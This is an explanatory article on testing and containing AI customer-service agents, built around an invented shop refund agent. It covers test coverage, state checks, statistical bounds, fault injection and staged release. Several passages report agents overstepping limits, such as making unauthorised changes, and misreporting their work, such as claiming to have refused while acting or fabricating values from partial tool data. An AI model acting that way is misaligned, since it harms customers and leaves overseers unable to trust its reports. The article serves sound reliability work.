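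Anthropic's evaluations didn't reveal the problem. The company says they were too noisy and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which hides the damage in a score for the whole task. Users' complaints prompted the investigation, but they were confusing because each fault affected different people on different platforms. A shop testing its agent in mid-August would probably not have noticed the problem. Only 0.8% of requests were affected, so a test of 100 separate requests had a 45% chance of including no affected requests.

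The software around a model can have a similar effect. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes in its coding agent and related products. The service developers use to access the models directly was unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so users reported very different symptoms.

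Outsiders can't easily rule out such changes. Liu and colleagues checked that the model names they requested matched the names that came back, but OpenAI's responses contained no identifier for the version that produced them, so they can't be sure the model stayed the same during their two-day experiment.

### Repetition, wording and faults together

Real traffic combines these complications, and Gupta designed ReliabilityBench to vary several of them at once. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task comes in its original wording and in two altered versions. The lighter version substitutes synonyms and changes date formats and the order of the conditions. The heavier one also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and has the user correct something partway through. Gupta ran each version twice with working tools and twice with tools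 that failed on roughly 15% to 20% of calls.

Heavier rewording alone cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%. When requests were reworded and tools also failed, Gemini's rate fell to 84.0%.

The effect of the tool faults is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. According to the introduction, faults hurt more than rewording. But in the results, the loss from faults is 7.5 percentage points for one agent design and 10.0 for another, exactly the same as the loss from rewording. In a separate experiment, the success rate was 96.3% with a mixture of faults, almost the same as the 96.9% for unaltered requests.

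That experiment also tested faults one at a time. Agents succeeded least often under rate limits (93.8%), because they tended to give up instead of waiting, and most often under timeouts (98.8%). Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs and could be chance. These results don't support a drop as large as the one Gupta advises developers to expect, from 90% on a benchmark to between 70% and 80% in production.

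*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton, found that recent models withstand tool faults better than rewording. The two models Gupta tested are much older and may have been worse at recovering from errors. The heavier rewordings also change the task, for example when a user corrects a date halfway through. ReliabilityBench has only 20 tasks and its figures conflict, so its results may not contradict Princeton's.

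The kind of fault probably matters more than either average. When ReliabilityBench simulates a timeout, it returns an error without running the tool, so retrying is always safe. Its 98.8% is therefore not evidence about the timeout in the kettle example, where the refund had already gone through.

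## Why do happy-path tests miss these failures?

Suppose the shop's developers write ten tests before launching the agent. Each test gives the agent one request in a fresh copy of the shop's systems, then checks either a tool call or the agent's reply.

| Case | Customer's request | The test passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Refund a cracked kettle | The agent calls refund_order |
| 2 | Refund a chipped mug | The agent calls refund_order |
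| 3 | Refund a leaking teapot | The reply confirms a refund |
| 4 | Cancel an order that hasn't shipped | The agent calls cancel_order |
| 5 | Cancel an order placed by mistake | The reply confirms the cancellation |
| 6 | Change the delivery address | The agent calls change_order |
| 7 | Swap a blue cup for a green one | The agent calls change_order |
| 8 | Remove one item from an order | The reply confirms the removal |
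| 9 | Say when an order arrived | The reply contains the right date |
| 10 | Refund a €140 food mixer | The agent calls escalate |

The agent passes all ten cases, but this is weak evidence of how it will do in production because the cases don't match what customers ask for, the checks use the wrong evidence, and each case ran only once.

### Cases that don't match the traffic

The developers wrote the suite by going through the agent's tools, so half of it covers changes and cancellations. The shop's customers mostly want other things. These invented figures show how their requests might break down:

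| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Cases in the suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question about an order or delivery | 38% | 1 |
| Change or cancellation before shipping | 16% | 5 |
| Refund that lacks details or falls outside the policy | 14% | 0 |
| Clear refund within the policy | 12% | 3 |
| Several requests at once | 11% | 0 |
| Anything else | 7% | 0 |
| Refund above €100 | 2% | 1 |

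The suite has no cases for 32% of the traffic. If the agent fails 1% of the time on the kinds of request the suite covers and 20% of the time on the rest, it has about a 90% chance of passing all ten tests. In production, it will fail on 7.1% of requests, or about 1,400 in 20,000.

Software reliability engineers call a list like this, with the share of each kind of use, an operational profile. John Musa, one of the founders of the field, describes how to use one in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. In his example, testers of an AT&T call-forwarding service had 500 test cases to distribute, and they gave 85 of them, or 17%, to fax calls to match the profile. In Musa (1999), a slide version of the same example, three kinds of call account for half of all use. By this method, the shop would use about four of its ten cases for questions about orders and only one or two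 for changes and cancellations.

Musa also gives critical operations extra tests. If tests were allocated by share of traffic, refunds above €100 would get only one case in 50, although mistakes there cost the most. Adding more cases for these refunds makes sense, but the suite then no longer mirrors the traffic, so the shop would have to weight the results by actual traffic shares before estimating an overall failure rate.

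Teams often worry that they don't know how customers will use a product. In Musa's experience, the usage figures usually exist somewhere in the business, and even a rough profile of that use is much better than none. At AT&T, customers reported a tenth as many problems with a telephone switching system after the company adopted usage profiles and related practices. This is weak evidence of how much the profile itself helped, because it compares only two releases of one product and Musa taught courses in the method.

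An agent's traffic is also harder to profile than a telephone system's. Testers can sort fax calls by a few inputs, such as whether the number is local, but customers can phrase a refund request in endless ways. The suite has three cases for clear refunds, all written in tidy sentences with an order number. Having a language model play the customer adds some variety, but most simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones.

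### Checks that look at the wrong evidence

Case 3 passes whenever the reply confirms a refund, even if refund_order returned an error. Using a second language model to judge the conversation doesn't reliably solve this, because the agent's false claim can mislead it.

An agent's reply can even contradict what it did. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks. In one task, the agent should stop if a company's review board hasn't approved a change to the company's systems. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but said it had refused. A test that checked only the reply would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals. Khurdi expected this from agents generally, but the other model families rarely or never did it.

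Case 1 instead checks only that the agent calls refund_order, so it would still pass if the agent refunded €50 rather than €38, refunded someone else's kettle, or sent the refund twice after a timeout.

Checking the records would catch many of these mistakes, but only if the check covers enough of the records. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from formal program specification to separate the requirement that the requested change happened (the postcondition) from the requirement that nothing else changed (the frame condition). For the kettle, the postcondition is a single refund of €38, and the frame condition is that the tea tin and every other record stay as they were.

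To check whether two benchmarks enforce both requirements, Abrich made small edits to correct solutions and ran the official tests on the results. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. They were less reliable when a run did the work and then repeated its last action. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to colleagues who still owe money for a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, but a run that sent one twice also passed because the tests looked up each request by its recipient and didn't count the requests.

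Repeating an action changed the data in five of the 16 groups of tasks that Abrich examined, and the tests missed the change in two of those five. A line added to the tests to count new records caught every duplicate and still accepted every correct run. In WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, the check on submitted forms accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field.

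Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests' code, so these numbers don't measure how often real mistakes get through. But agents do make this kind of mistake. In 29 of the failed runs that AppWorld's developers published, the agent sent the same payment request twice.

Khurdi found a similar gap in the task with the review board. The benchmark's checks test whether the agent reopened an incident and whether the change is still at the right stage. Three of the models made unauthorised changes in 20 runs. In 18 of these runs, they edited something these checks don't cover, such as the description or the implementation plan, and all 18 passed. Khurdi calls these edits irreversible damage, which seems too strong for a description that somebody could restore, but the checks would have missed a more harmful edit in the same places.

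Tests of programming work have gaps too. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 44 of 133 altered versions of correct solutions passed the official tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. At least 15 of those deserved to pass because the alteration didn't change the result.

A more basic gap in the shop's suite is that it contains no request the agent should refuse. For example, no customer asks for a refund on day 41. Case 10 comes closest, since the policy forbids the agent from refunding the mixer on its own. But an agent that calls `escalate`, gets an error and then refunds €70 twice will still pass, because the test never checks for a refund.

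A test that checks for the absence of an action can pass a broken agent. According to *Veritas*, the reference solutions for 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench change nothing in the database. An agent that did nothing at all would leave the right records every time, so checking the records alone can't show whether an agent was right to refuse or wasn't working.

### How little a clean result proves

Even with the right test cases and checks, a single run can easily miss a failure. Khurdi looked at 13 model-task combinations in which the model did damage at least once. On average, one test run had an 80% chance of showing nothing wrong. For a separate group of models the figure was 57.5%, but that is based on only five combinations.

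Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the review-board task. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. The shop could detect this inconsistency with pass^k, but it would have to run each case several times.

The paper's title overstates the result, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would occur on some runs and not others. Other failures are much more repeatable. Claude Opus 5 failed some ThinkingBox tasks every time, so a single run of any of them would have exposed the failure.

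For a whole suite, simple arithmetic gives the highest failure rate that a clean result can't rule out. Let p be the agent's true failure rate on real requests. A randomly chosen request succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n independent requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

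An agent that passes all 50 tests could still have a failure rate of 5.8%. If the rate were any higher, 50 passes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. A 5.8% rate means about 1,160 failures in 20,000 requests. The agent may well do much better, but 50 clean tests can't show that it does.

As a shortcut, p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. The rule gives 6% for 50 tests, close to the exact 5.8%, and 30% for ten tests, where the exact bound is 26%.

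| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 20,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | about 5,180 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 1,160 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 200 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 20 |

Few test suites are large enough for the last row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed eight public sets of prompts that test whether models produce harmful output. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to establish a rate of 0.1%. A model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none on a set of 313 prompts 73% of the time.

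Failures raise the number of tests needed. If one of the shop's 50 tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to 9.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automatically trained control systems, calculates how many runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

Developers can't restore the lower bound by fixing the failed case and rerunning the same 50 tests. They have now adjusted the agent to those tests, so passing them is no longer evidence of how it will handle requests the developers haven't seen.

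All of these bounds require tests drawn independently and at random from real traffic. The shop's agent fails on 7.1% of real requests, but on only 1% of requests of the kinds in the suite. If the developers wrote 50 tests of those kinds, the agent would pass them all about 60% of the time, and the formula would then give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, below the true 7.1%. With 50 requests picked at random from the traffic, the agent would pass them all less than 3% of the time.

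Tests that resemble each other also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. *VeRA* (2026) describes an expert review that found no errors in 209 automatically generated variants of maths problems. If every variant counts separately, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%. But variants made from the same original may share an error, and counting each of the 149 originals once raises the bound to 2.0%.

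The loss would be greater if the shop produced its 50 tests by wording each of its ten cases in five ways. If all five wordings of a case always passed or failed together, the 50 tests would provide only as much evidence as ten, and the bound would be 26%. Running the ten cases 300 times each would produce 3,000 results, but they would measure only how reliably the agent handles those ten requests.

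The evidence also goes out of date. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration a company deploys. They want the company to retest whatever a change to the model, the instructions or a tool could affect. Retesting is manageable with ten cases but expensive with 3,000.

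### When the test is wrong

An agent can fail a test without making a mistake. In case 2, the test database lists the chipped mug's arrival date as 1 March. By mid-April the 30 days have passed, so an agent that follows the policy refuses the refund and fails the test. If the developers respond by loosening the agent's instructions, the test will pass, but the agent will also pay late refunds.

τ-bench had errors of this sort in about half of its airline tasks. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task and list 24 of the 50 airline tasks in which the expected actions needed correcting. They also judged 31 of the 50 customer instructions too vague. For example, a customer may ask to pay with "the credit card" when the profile contains two, and the test accepts only one.

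Some of the answer keys required agents to break the airline's policy. In one task, the expected solution gives a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, which this passenger doesn't want to do, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. Other keys required the agent to cancel a booking before the customer had chosen which one to cancel. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page describing the tasks that remain after removing the faulty ones, also mentions wrong passenger details and dates in the past that made the requested action impossible.

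After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the airline tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. Part of the gain probably comes from the clearer customer instructions they added at the same time.

The number 24 may be too high, though. τ-bench compares the final records, so corrections that only remove unnecessary lookups wouldn't change a score, and one of the 24 corrections removes flight searches and a calculation. At least one other correction is debatable. In that task, a passenger says someone approved a cancellation over the phone. The original key left the booking alone, and the corrected one cancels it. The passenger's word isn't proof of approval, so the original may have been better.

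*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Agents succeeded more often on these tasks than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. They weren't reliably more consistent between runs, so faulty tests don't explain why agents succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

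τ-bench isn't an isolated case. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which 28 tasks, about a third of the total, needed repairs. In 57% of them, the instruction didn't match what the test checked. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page, much like the date on the shop's mug.

Careful work can keep the error rate in answer keys much lower. An outside reviewer checked 50 cases from *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as ticket machines for public transport, and found one confirmed error, a fare for two adults that should have been for one.

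### What older systems suggest about testing errors

Conventional software also fails when developers test normal operation and neglect errors. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 serious failures that users reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost their data or normal access to the system.

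In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly signalled a minor error, but the code for handling it did the wrong thing. In one system, the error-handling code only logged a message and contained the comment "TODO". A rare restart then brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple testing of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the 48 catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistake was so basic, such as ignoring the error entirely, that a reviewer or an automatic checker could have spotted it without understanding the system. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty code would have failed. The remaining mishandled errors were complicated, and the developers probably wouldn't have thought of them.

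The 92% applies only to the catastrophic failures; the share was 25% among the other 150 failures. The study also leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, so we can't tell from it how often error handling goes wrong.

Much of an agent is ordinary software, and the lesson applies directly to that part. If the harness automatically retries a refund after a timeout, a test in which the payment system issues the refund but its reply is lost will expose the double refund. The shop's ten cases would miss it because none of them includes a tool error.

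The study also suggests testing combinations of events. Of the 198 failures, 77% required more than one event, such as a write followed by the start of another machine, but 90% required no more than three. Each case in the shop's suite contains a single request, so the suite can't show what happens when a customer accepts a refund and then asks for a replacement.

The lesson is weaker for decisions the model makes. In the older systems, 74% of the failures always recurred when the same events happened in the same order, so one good test was enough to find them. But an agent may handle the same timeout correctly nine times and make a duplicate payment on the tenth. A reviewer also cannot search a model for empty error handlers, as the automatic checker did in the older systems.

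Those errors also came with a clear signal. But agents seem to invent data mostly when a tool reports success and returns nothing usable, and a refund on day 41 produces no error at all. A wrong refund also affects one customer, so it is more like the 150 failures in which error handling usually wasn't to blame. Simple error tests would probably catch many of the faults in the shop's harness and tools, but the 58% can't be used to estimate how many agent failures they would prevent.

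### Why developers still run happy-path tests first

The ten tests take an afternoon to write and a few minutes to run. LangChain, which sells testing software, says in its *Agent Evaluation Readiness Checklist* that they also provide a baseline while the design is still changing. Anthropic says tests are especially useful early on because they make a team spell out what the agent should do. For example, whoever writes case 10 has to decide what happens to a refund above €100.

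The tests are also good at catching regressions, which are failures in something that used to work. LangChain advises developers to keep regression tests separate from harder tests of what an agent can do, and expects the regression tests to pass almost every time. The company behind Descript, a video editor with an agent, runs two suites this way.

How well the shop's suite catches a regression depends on the size of the change. If an update breaks refund_order completely, cases 1 and 2 won't reveal it, because they only check that the agent made the call, but versions of them that checked the records would fail immediately. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% on every kind of request in the suite, all ten tests will still pass about 60% of the time. Even if the failure rate stays at 1%, the suite will give false alarms, with at least one test failing in about one run out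 of ten.

These limits are a good reason to add other tests while keeping the simple ones. Musa's procedure in the StickyMinds article begins by testing each function on its own, with as little outside influence as possible. Testers then run many cases at once and at random times, in proportions that follow the operational profile. The double refund to the couple with a shared account could appear at that stage, because it takes two conversations about the same order, and the ten-case suite runs only one per order.

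## Which tests and limits would catch or contain these failures?

The shop can keep its ten-case suite as a quick check after every change. The shop also needs cases aimed at each kind of failure, to find what the suite misses. Some failures will still get through, so it needs limits that work even when the model is wrong.

### A test plan for the shop

| Test | Failure it targets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
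| Terminal-state check | Wrong tool or argument, false success | After the kettle refund, the payments table has one new entry for €38 and nothing unrelated has changed |
| Repeated runs | Success on one attempt and failure on the next | The agent handles the same request 20 times, each time with fresh records |
| Reworded request | Misreading of untidy language | The customer writes "cancel" for a delivered kettle, or types 4471 instead of 4417 |
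| Fault injection | Invented data, repeated actions | find_order returns "ok" without a delivery date, or the reply to a successful refund gets lost |
| Request to refuse or escalate | Unauthorised action | A customer reports damage on day 41, or wants €140 back while escalate is down |
| Replayed production trace | Problems the developers didn't think of | A real customer asks for three things in one message |

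Every test case should end with a check of the records' final state, whatever else it tests. The simplest way to define forbidden changes is to forbid every change the task doesn't require. The developers prepare a copy of the records as they should look after the task, and the test fails if the actual records differ from that copy in any way.

ThinkingBox compares records this way, and Li and colleagues measured what weaker checks would have missed in 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. A test that checked only whether the agent ended the conversation normally and made at least one call of a kind that changes records would have passed 81% of these attempts. A test that also checked that the last tool result contained no error would have passed 67%. The records contained unwanted extra changes in 43% of the failures and lacked a required change in 25%. The weaker checks were deliberately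 crude, so a careful reviewer would catch more of the failures.

The shop has to decide how many failures to accept across repeated runs, because requiring a perfect result would block nearly every agent. If it writes 30 cases and runs each 20 times, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every case would make about six mistakes in the 600 runs. It would finish with no mistakes only about once in every 400 times the shop ran the full test.

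A more workable rule would be that no run may move money wrongly and pass^5 across the suite must be at least 90%. With 20 runs, a case scores 100% if it never fails, 75% if it fails once and 55% if it fails twice. The agent with a 99% success rate would average about 95%, and one with a 95% rate about 77%. An agent that always passes 27 cases and never passes the other three would also reach 90%, so the developers still have to look at each case.

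The runs are fairly cheap. On ThinkingBox, model use costs an estimated average of 9 cents per attempt for GPT-5.4 and 32 cents for Claude Opus 5, so 600 runs of similar length would cost about $50 and $190 respectively. Writing and reviewing the cases will probably cost more.

If the test system breaks down, the run provides no evidence about the agent's decisions. OpenEnv, a framework that can run ThinkingBox, reports these breakdowns separately from failed tasks. This is suitable for the shop's test suite, but the shop should include breakdowns in its production figures because customers experience them too.

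### Faults worth injecting

In *Agent Tool Call Failure Testing*, Ganglani (2026) recommends about a dozen automated tests that replace the real tools with a stand-in. The stand-in deliberately produces timeouts, rate limits, malformed results, and successful actions whose replies get lost. Ganglani is a practitioner, and the advice is based partly on running a publishing system with seven agents.

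Experimental evidence supports testing agents with faults that look like success. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and injected nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data and no error, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied it permission. In one example, an agent reports total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because the result contained only half the rows.

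A fault test can also pass because the fault never took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two faults that targeted a particular tool took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. Kaynar and colleagues found that shortening a result changed nothing in 84 of 307 runs, in some cases because the result had only one row. The shop's tests should record whether the fault changed what the agent saw, and count separately the runs where it didn't.

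Once a fault test fails, developers need to know whether their fix works. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records a run with working tools, then repeats it with a single tool result changed. The developer applies a fix and runs the agent again with the same fault. For the weakest of the five agents tested, automatic retries raised its passes in timeout scenarios from three in ten to all ten. With outdated data, it still passed only three or four in ten, whichever fix was applied. Ten scenarios per fault is a small number, but the difference makes sense because a retry usually returns the same outdated value.

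### One case in full

This case combines a misleading word, a missing value and a refund that the shop doesn't authorise.

| Part of the case | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Date | 15 June, fixed inside the test |
| Order 4417 | A kettle for €38, delivered on 5 May, and a tea tin for €12, still in the warehouse |
| Order 4471 | Another customer's kettle, delivered on 10 June |
| Payments and tickets | No earlier refunds and no open tickets |
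| Customer's first message | "The kettle in order 4417 came with a cracked lid. Please cancel it and give me my money back." |
| Customer's answers, if asked | The kettle arrived "a few weeks ago"; yes to any refund; happy to wait for a colleague |
| Injected fault | Every lookup of order 4417 succeeds but leaves out the kettle's delivery date |
| Required change | One ticket that hands the kettle refund to a colleague |
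| Forbidden changes | Everything else, including a refund, a cancellation or a second ticket |
| Final message | Contains no delivery date and doesn't claim that the customer has a refund |

The part of the lookup about the kettle looks like this:

`{"status":"ok","item":"kettle","price":38.00,"state":"delivered","delivered_on":null}`

The agent needs the delivery date to apply the 30-day rule, and "a few weeks ago" is too vague. The agent must escalate anything the policy doesn't cover, so it should open a ticket. The delivery was in fact 41 days ago, so a refund would be unauthorised.

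An agent that reacts to the word "cancel" will cancel the tea tin, and one that assumes "a few weeks" means less than 30 days will refund the kettle. Both errors show up in the records, but an invented delivery date may appear only in the final message. Ordinary code can search the message for dates that no tool returned, and a language model can check for the false claim if it is given the tool results and a specific question.

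The run tests the fault only if the agent looks up order 4417. An agent that escalates immediately leaves the right records but doesn't show how it handles the missing date.

An agent that escalates everything would also pass this case, so the test suite needs two more cases. In one, the lookup shows delivery on 9 June, and the agent must pay the refund. In the other, the lookup shows 5 May, and the agent must refuse without changing anything.

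The case itself also needs testing. Li and colleagues had reviewers confirm that each ThinkingBox case rejects missing, wrong and extra changes, as well as an agent that does nothing. The shop can do this with three scripted runs: a correct one that should pass, one that does nothing and should fail, and one that creates the right ticket twice and should also fail.

### Replaying real conversations

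To replay a production trace, the shop restores its records to their state at the start of a past conversation and gives a new version of the agent the same first message. As long as the agent makes the same calls as before, the harness can return the stored results. Mazumder and Lia's software also returns stored results, but sends later calls to the real tools once the agent takes a different path. The shop would have to send those calls to a test copy instead, or a replay could pay a refund again.

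The customer's side is harder to replay. If the old agent asked whether to refund €38 and the new one asks whether to cancel, the stored "yes" no longer answers the question. A simulated customer can take over at that point, but it's probably easier to deal with than the real one. Or the replay can stop there and a colleague can judge the agent's next step, which takes more work but keeps the real customer's wording.

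Ganglani suggests storing traces of good runs and comparing later runs with them step by step. This helps reveal when an update has changed the agent's behaviour, but it works less well as a pass/fail test, because an agent can make an extra lookup and still handle the request correctly.

Real traces also contain names, addresses and payment details. The shop has to replace these without breaking the links between records, since a refund only makes sense with the order and payment it belongs to.

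### Releasing in stages

An agent that passes these tests has only met conditions that the shop set up. The shop can then expose it to real conditions gradually. In these figures, the shop again receives 20,000 requests a month.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running: the agent proposes and nothing is executed | Wrong choices on the real mix of requests | What happens after the agent changes something |
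| 1% of traffic | False claims to customers, trouble with real payments | Rare failures, problems under heavy load |
| 25% of traffic, then all of it | Rarer failures, slow tools, conflicts between conversations | Failures that nobody checks for |

During shadow running, staff handle every conversation as usual while the agent reads along. The agent can look up records, but the harness stores its refunds and cancellations as proposals instead of executing them. A reviewer then compares the proposals with what the staff did.

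The comparison works best for the agent's first decision. After the agent proposes a refund, it gets no refund number back, and the customer replies to the colleague's message instead of the agent's. Shadow running therefore can't show whether the agent would pay twice after a timeout or report a failed refund as done. It also misses any mistake the colleague makes too, such as refunding a polite customer on day 41. The shop also pays for the model while colleagues still do all the work.

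With 1% of traffic, the agent would handle 200 conversations in a month. If a colleague checks all of them and finds no mistakes, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of not appearing among those 200.

The shop should pick these customers at random, because easy cases would make the agent look better than it is. It should also assign whole accounts rather than individual conversations. The couple writing about the same order would then both reach the agent once in 100 times instead of once in 10,000, so the conflict between their conversations would be more likely to appear early.

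At 25%, the agent handles 5,000 conversations a month, which would almost certainly include the failure that occurs once in 1,000. Colleagues can't read that many conversations closely, so the shop would have to rely on random samples and automatic checks, such as one for customers who have received more money than they paid. The shop can easily go back a stage for new conversations, but that doesn't reverse what the agent has already done.

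The case for staged release is based on general software practice and on arithmetic like this. Nobody seems to know how many agent failures it prevents. A major change to the model, the tools or the policy makes the results of earlier stages less informative, so the shop would have to repeat at least some of those stages.

### Limits that hold when the model errs

| Limit | In the shop | What it costs |
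| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow credentials | The agent can reach only the logged-in customer's orders | Engineers have to set up and maintain the access rules, and someone writing for a relative needs a colleague |
| Spending caps | Refunds can't exceed the item's price, €100 per order or €4,000 a day in total | A busy sale can block legitimate refunds |
| Approval | A colleague confirms unusual or irreversible actions | Customers wait, and colleagues may approve without reading |
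| Idempotent operations | A retried refund doesn't pay again | Each tool needs extra code and has to store its keys |
| Durable record of progress | After a crash, the harness knows which steps are complete | More storage and another component to maintain |
| Undo | The warehouse keeps cancelled items reserved for an hour | The shop can't sell those items in the meantime |

Narrow credentials and caps let the software enforce part of the shop's policy. If a customer mistypes 4417 as 4471, the lookup fails instead of returning a stranger's order. At PocketOS, a token restricted to web addresses couldn't have deleted the database. The shop can also have refund_order reject refunds for kettles delivered more than 30 days ago, so a persistent customer can't talk the agent into one.

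A cap has to add up related payments, or an agent can refund €140 as two payments of €70. A daily cap limits losses but doesn't prevent them. If the shop normally refunds €3,000 a day and the cap is €4,000, a fault that adds €900 a day in wrong refunds never reaches the cap.

The shop can also cap attempts and running time. Babu and Agrawal tested a harness that matches its response to the type of fault, checks the result, and stops when its budget runs out. It completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retries alone, although the tests were mostly scripted.

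Limits also get in the agent's way, and agents sometimes respond by taking a shortcut. The shop should therefore test what the agent does when it reaches a limit, and make sure that `escalate` works then.

### Approvals that people read

The shop receives about 2,400 clear refund requests within its policy each month, and another 400 for more than €100. A colleague with 20 hours a month for approvals could spend 30 seconds on each of the 2,400, or three minutes on each of the 400 if only large refunds needed approval. Requiring approval for fewer actions leaves more time to check each one, but the small refunds then depend on other limits.

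The shop can check whether colleagues still read the requests by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong one, with the payment blocked, and counting how often they approve it. The approval screen should show the order record and the relevant rule, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The harness should then run exactly the call that was approved, once, and only if the order hasn't changed in the meantime.

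These are sensible design choices rather than tested results. Approval, like escalation, also stops working when nobody is on duty.

### Records of progress and ways to undo

A harness that crashes halfway through a refund needs a record of what it had already done. *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026), by a Microsoft engineer, gives the example of a support agent that opens a ticket just before the application times out. The chat history shows the user's request but not whether the work finished. Microsoft's software therefore stores the record of completed work separately from the conversation, so it can detect a repeated request even after deleting older messages to save space.

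The software will still repeat the step if the crash comes in the short interval after the ticketing system has opened the ticket and before the software has stored the completion record. The ticketing system then needs its own way to recognise the repeated request, such as an idempotency key. Durable records therefore reduce repeated actions, but tools still need to be idempotent.

An undo works only while the shop still controls the change. The shop can hold a tea tin from a cancelled order for an hour before selling it to someone else, but it can't easily take €38 back from a customer's card. It could instead delay each refund by an hour, but honest customers would notice the wait.

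Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time. An hour's delay doesn't help with a failure that goes unnoticed for weeks, as some of Wu's did. An undo should reverse only the agent's own change, because restoring an old copy of an order can also erase a new address the customer has entered since.

### Checking an answer before the customer sees it

None of these limits would stop the agent from promising a refund by Thursday. Instructing the agent to report whether a lookup worked can reduce invented data, and the harness can also compare the agent's answer with the tool results.

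Kaynar and colleagues tested such a check as part of a monitor. After an error, a stronger model watched the agent's steps and could send it corrections. When the agent gave its final answer, ordinary code searched the tool results for the answer's main values and recalculated any totals. If this check was inconclusive, a model checked whether the agent had answered the right question. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

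Using code seems important. An early version only had a model judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones. The better version still needed an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, mostly to watch the agent's steps, while the agent itself took about 11 steps.

The shop would need a stricter check. This one rejected an answer only if none of its main values appeared in a tool result. "Your €38 will arrive on Thursday" would pass because €38 appears in a tool result, even though Thursday doesn't. Checking every value would catch the date but would probably reject more correct answers. Neither version would reliably detect missing data, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

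### Training on terminal-state checks

Developers can also use the checks that grade an agent to train it. Microsoft did this with Qwen3.8-27B, the model that often changed a hotel booking without the required approval. The company used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward.

In each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of 18 tasks. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. Training then made the model more likely to repeat choices from successful attempts and less likely to repeat those from failed ones. This required both successes and failures on the same task, so Microsoft chose 187 training tasks that the model passed on some attempts and failed on others. None of them was among ThinkingBox's 507 test tasks.

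Microsoft's follow-up post on ThinkingBox reports that after 50 steps, the number of test tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the other results:

| Result on 507 tasks | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed on all 20 attempts | 38 (7.50%) | 107 (21.10%) |
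| pass@1 | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The 38 and the 107 are plain counts, unlike the pass^20 of 10.93% in Li and colleagues' paper, so they can be compared directly.

Training made the model much more consistent. In the hotel task, the trained model got every record right in 19 of 20 attempts. However, the number of tasks it passed at least once fell slightly. One explanation in the original post is that the model now favours approaches that usually work and has lost a few unlikely ones that occasionally did.

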